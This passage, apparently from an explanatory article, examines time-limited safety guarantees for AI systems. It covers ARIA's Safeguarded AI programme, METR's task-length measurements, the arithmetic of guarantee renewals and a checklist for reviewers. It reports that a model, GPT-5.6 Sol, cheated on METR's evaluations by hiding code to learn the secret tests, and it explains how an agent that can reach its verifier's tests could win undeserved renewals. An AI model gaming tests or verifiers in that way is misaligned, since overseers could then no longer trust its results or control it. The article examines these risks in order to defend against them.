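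Safety guarantees are least suited to AI systems that give people advice. Ammann herself does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, so she and Hatfield-Dodds largely agree about this use. A shorter period doesn't help, because a harmful minute of conversation is no easier to define than a harmful hour. Some narrow guarantees are still possible. If a medical assistant must enter every recommended dose in a form, a program can ensure that it never recommends more than 4 g of paracetamol a day, though the program cannot check whether the patient should have gone to hospital instead.

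It is unclear how much of the economy these uses cover. ARIA looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. One worth £300m a year would equal about 0.01 percent of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, so Ammann's argument that many narrow applications add up to a broad effect depends on there being a great many of them.

### What ARIA's programme has demonstrated

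The £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show AI systems doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine British research teams received funding to develop methods for this, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

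One of the projects concerns power grids. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes how network operators could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn together. Companies have held back from adopting this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The project has produced a learning method that accounts for the network's limits and uncertainty. Its researchers have also shown that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use in real time. They present neither result as a formal guarantee.

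Another team, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and selected the most promising applications. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners.

These projects have laid useful groundwork, but ARIA's programme page in early December 2026 listed no deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA has dropped the larger second phase for physical systems, but the first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and it may extend a few that have made exceptional progress. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will invite further applications in 2027.

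ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also inviting more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers will attack each finished system.

This work should show whether AI can reduce the effort of writing proofs enough to make them practical for ordinary software. It will probably show less about time-limited guarantees, because a proof about a program's code usually has no end date. The projects on containing agents may be an exception if they include rules for stopping and renewal.

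In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Supporters replied that less than a year had passed since the paper appeared. That was a reasonable answer then, but it is weaker now that more than two and a half years have passed. But ARIA did not cite any failure of the physical projects among its reasons for changing course. The cancelled second phase would have been a good test of whether such guarantees work in practice, and a result either way is now less likely.

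### Longer tasks and short guarantees

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks comes from METR, a research group. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection.

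Newer models have been even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model hid code in its draft answers to find out what the secret tests contained. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

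A METR figure of 12 hours means that a model has a 50 percent chance of success at tasks that take a person 12 hours. A safety guarantee requires a far higher success rate. If the model's chance of failing were constant for each minute's worth of human work, it would succeed at 99 percent of tasks that take a person about 10 minutes, and at 99.9 percent of tasks that take about one minute. The true relationship may be different, and most failures do no harm, but METR's figure does not measure how long a model is safe.

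Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures also exaggerate what models can do in real workplaces, where tasks are less clearly defined. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Naam is a commentator who disputes forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but his point about less clearly defined tasks is widely accepted, and Lee makes it too.

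Even if Naam is right about the pace, tasks are getting longer, and a longer task needs more renewals if the guarantee period stays the same. Suppose a software task takes 600 actions, each guarantee covers 20 actions, and the verifier approves 98 percent of renewals. The task needs 30 approvals, including the first, and has a 55 percent chance of getting them all. A task twice as long has a 30 percent chance. If a refusal means starting again, short guarantees soon become impractical. If the agent can instead save its work and wait for a person to resolve the problem, the longer task needs such help only 1.2 times on average.

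People cannot do most of these checks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. A careful safety check by people could easily take as long, though METR's work was not a safety check. If a system had to stop for two weeks at each renewal and τ were 100 weeks, the simple model would give a best period of 13 weeks. No existing method can prove that an AI agent with a wide range of tasks will be safe for that long.

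Software can check much faster, but the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the agent must not be able to influence the result. If the verifier renews a software agent's guarantee whenever the agent's code passes a set of tests, an agent that can read or change those tests can get a renewal it doesn't deserve. The tests and the verifier should run where the agent cannot reach them.

### Questions for anyone offering a short guarantee

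A reviewer can ask the following questions about any of these systems. The answers on the right may all be true, but each is a reason to ask for more detail.

| Question | An answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| What exactly must not happen, and how long after the last action does harm still count? | "There will be no incidents during the session." |
| Which assumptions does the proof need, and how soon would you notice if one became false? | "We tested the model thoroughly before launch." |
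| How much could the system do between two checks if it behaved as badly as possible? | "It has always behaved well." |
| Can the next period start from every state in which this one might end? | "We have never had a problem at renewal." |
| What happens if nobody renews the guarantee? | "The operator gets a reminder." |
| How long does the backup plan take, and what does it use up? | "The system can stop at any time." |
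| Does the backup depend on any part that could fail together with the main system? | "They run different software." |
| What is the total chance of harm over the whole deployment, including every copy? | "It is less than one in a million per hour." |
| How often does the verifier refuse, and can you show an action that it would block? | "It has never had to refuse anything." |
| Why did you choose this length, and what would change if it were half or twice as long? | "An hour is the standard setting." |
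| How much useful work does the system finish with all the checks switched on? | "The checks have no effect on performance." |
| Has anything changed since you completed the proof, including the model, its tools and its surroundings? | "Only a minor update." |
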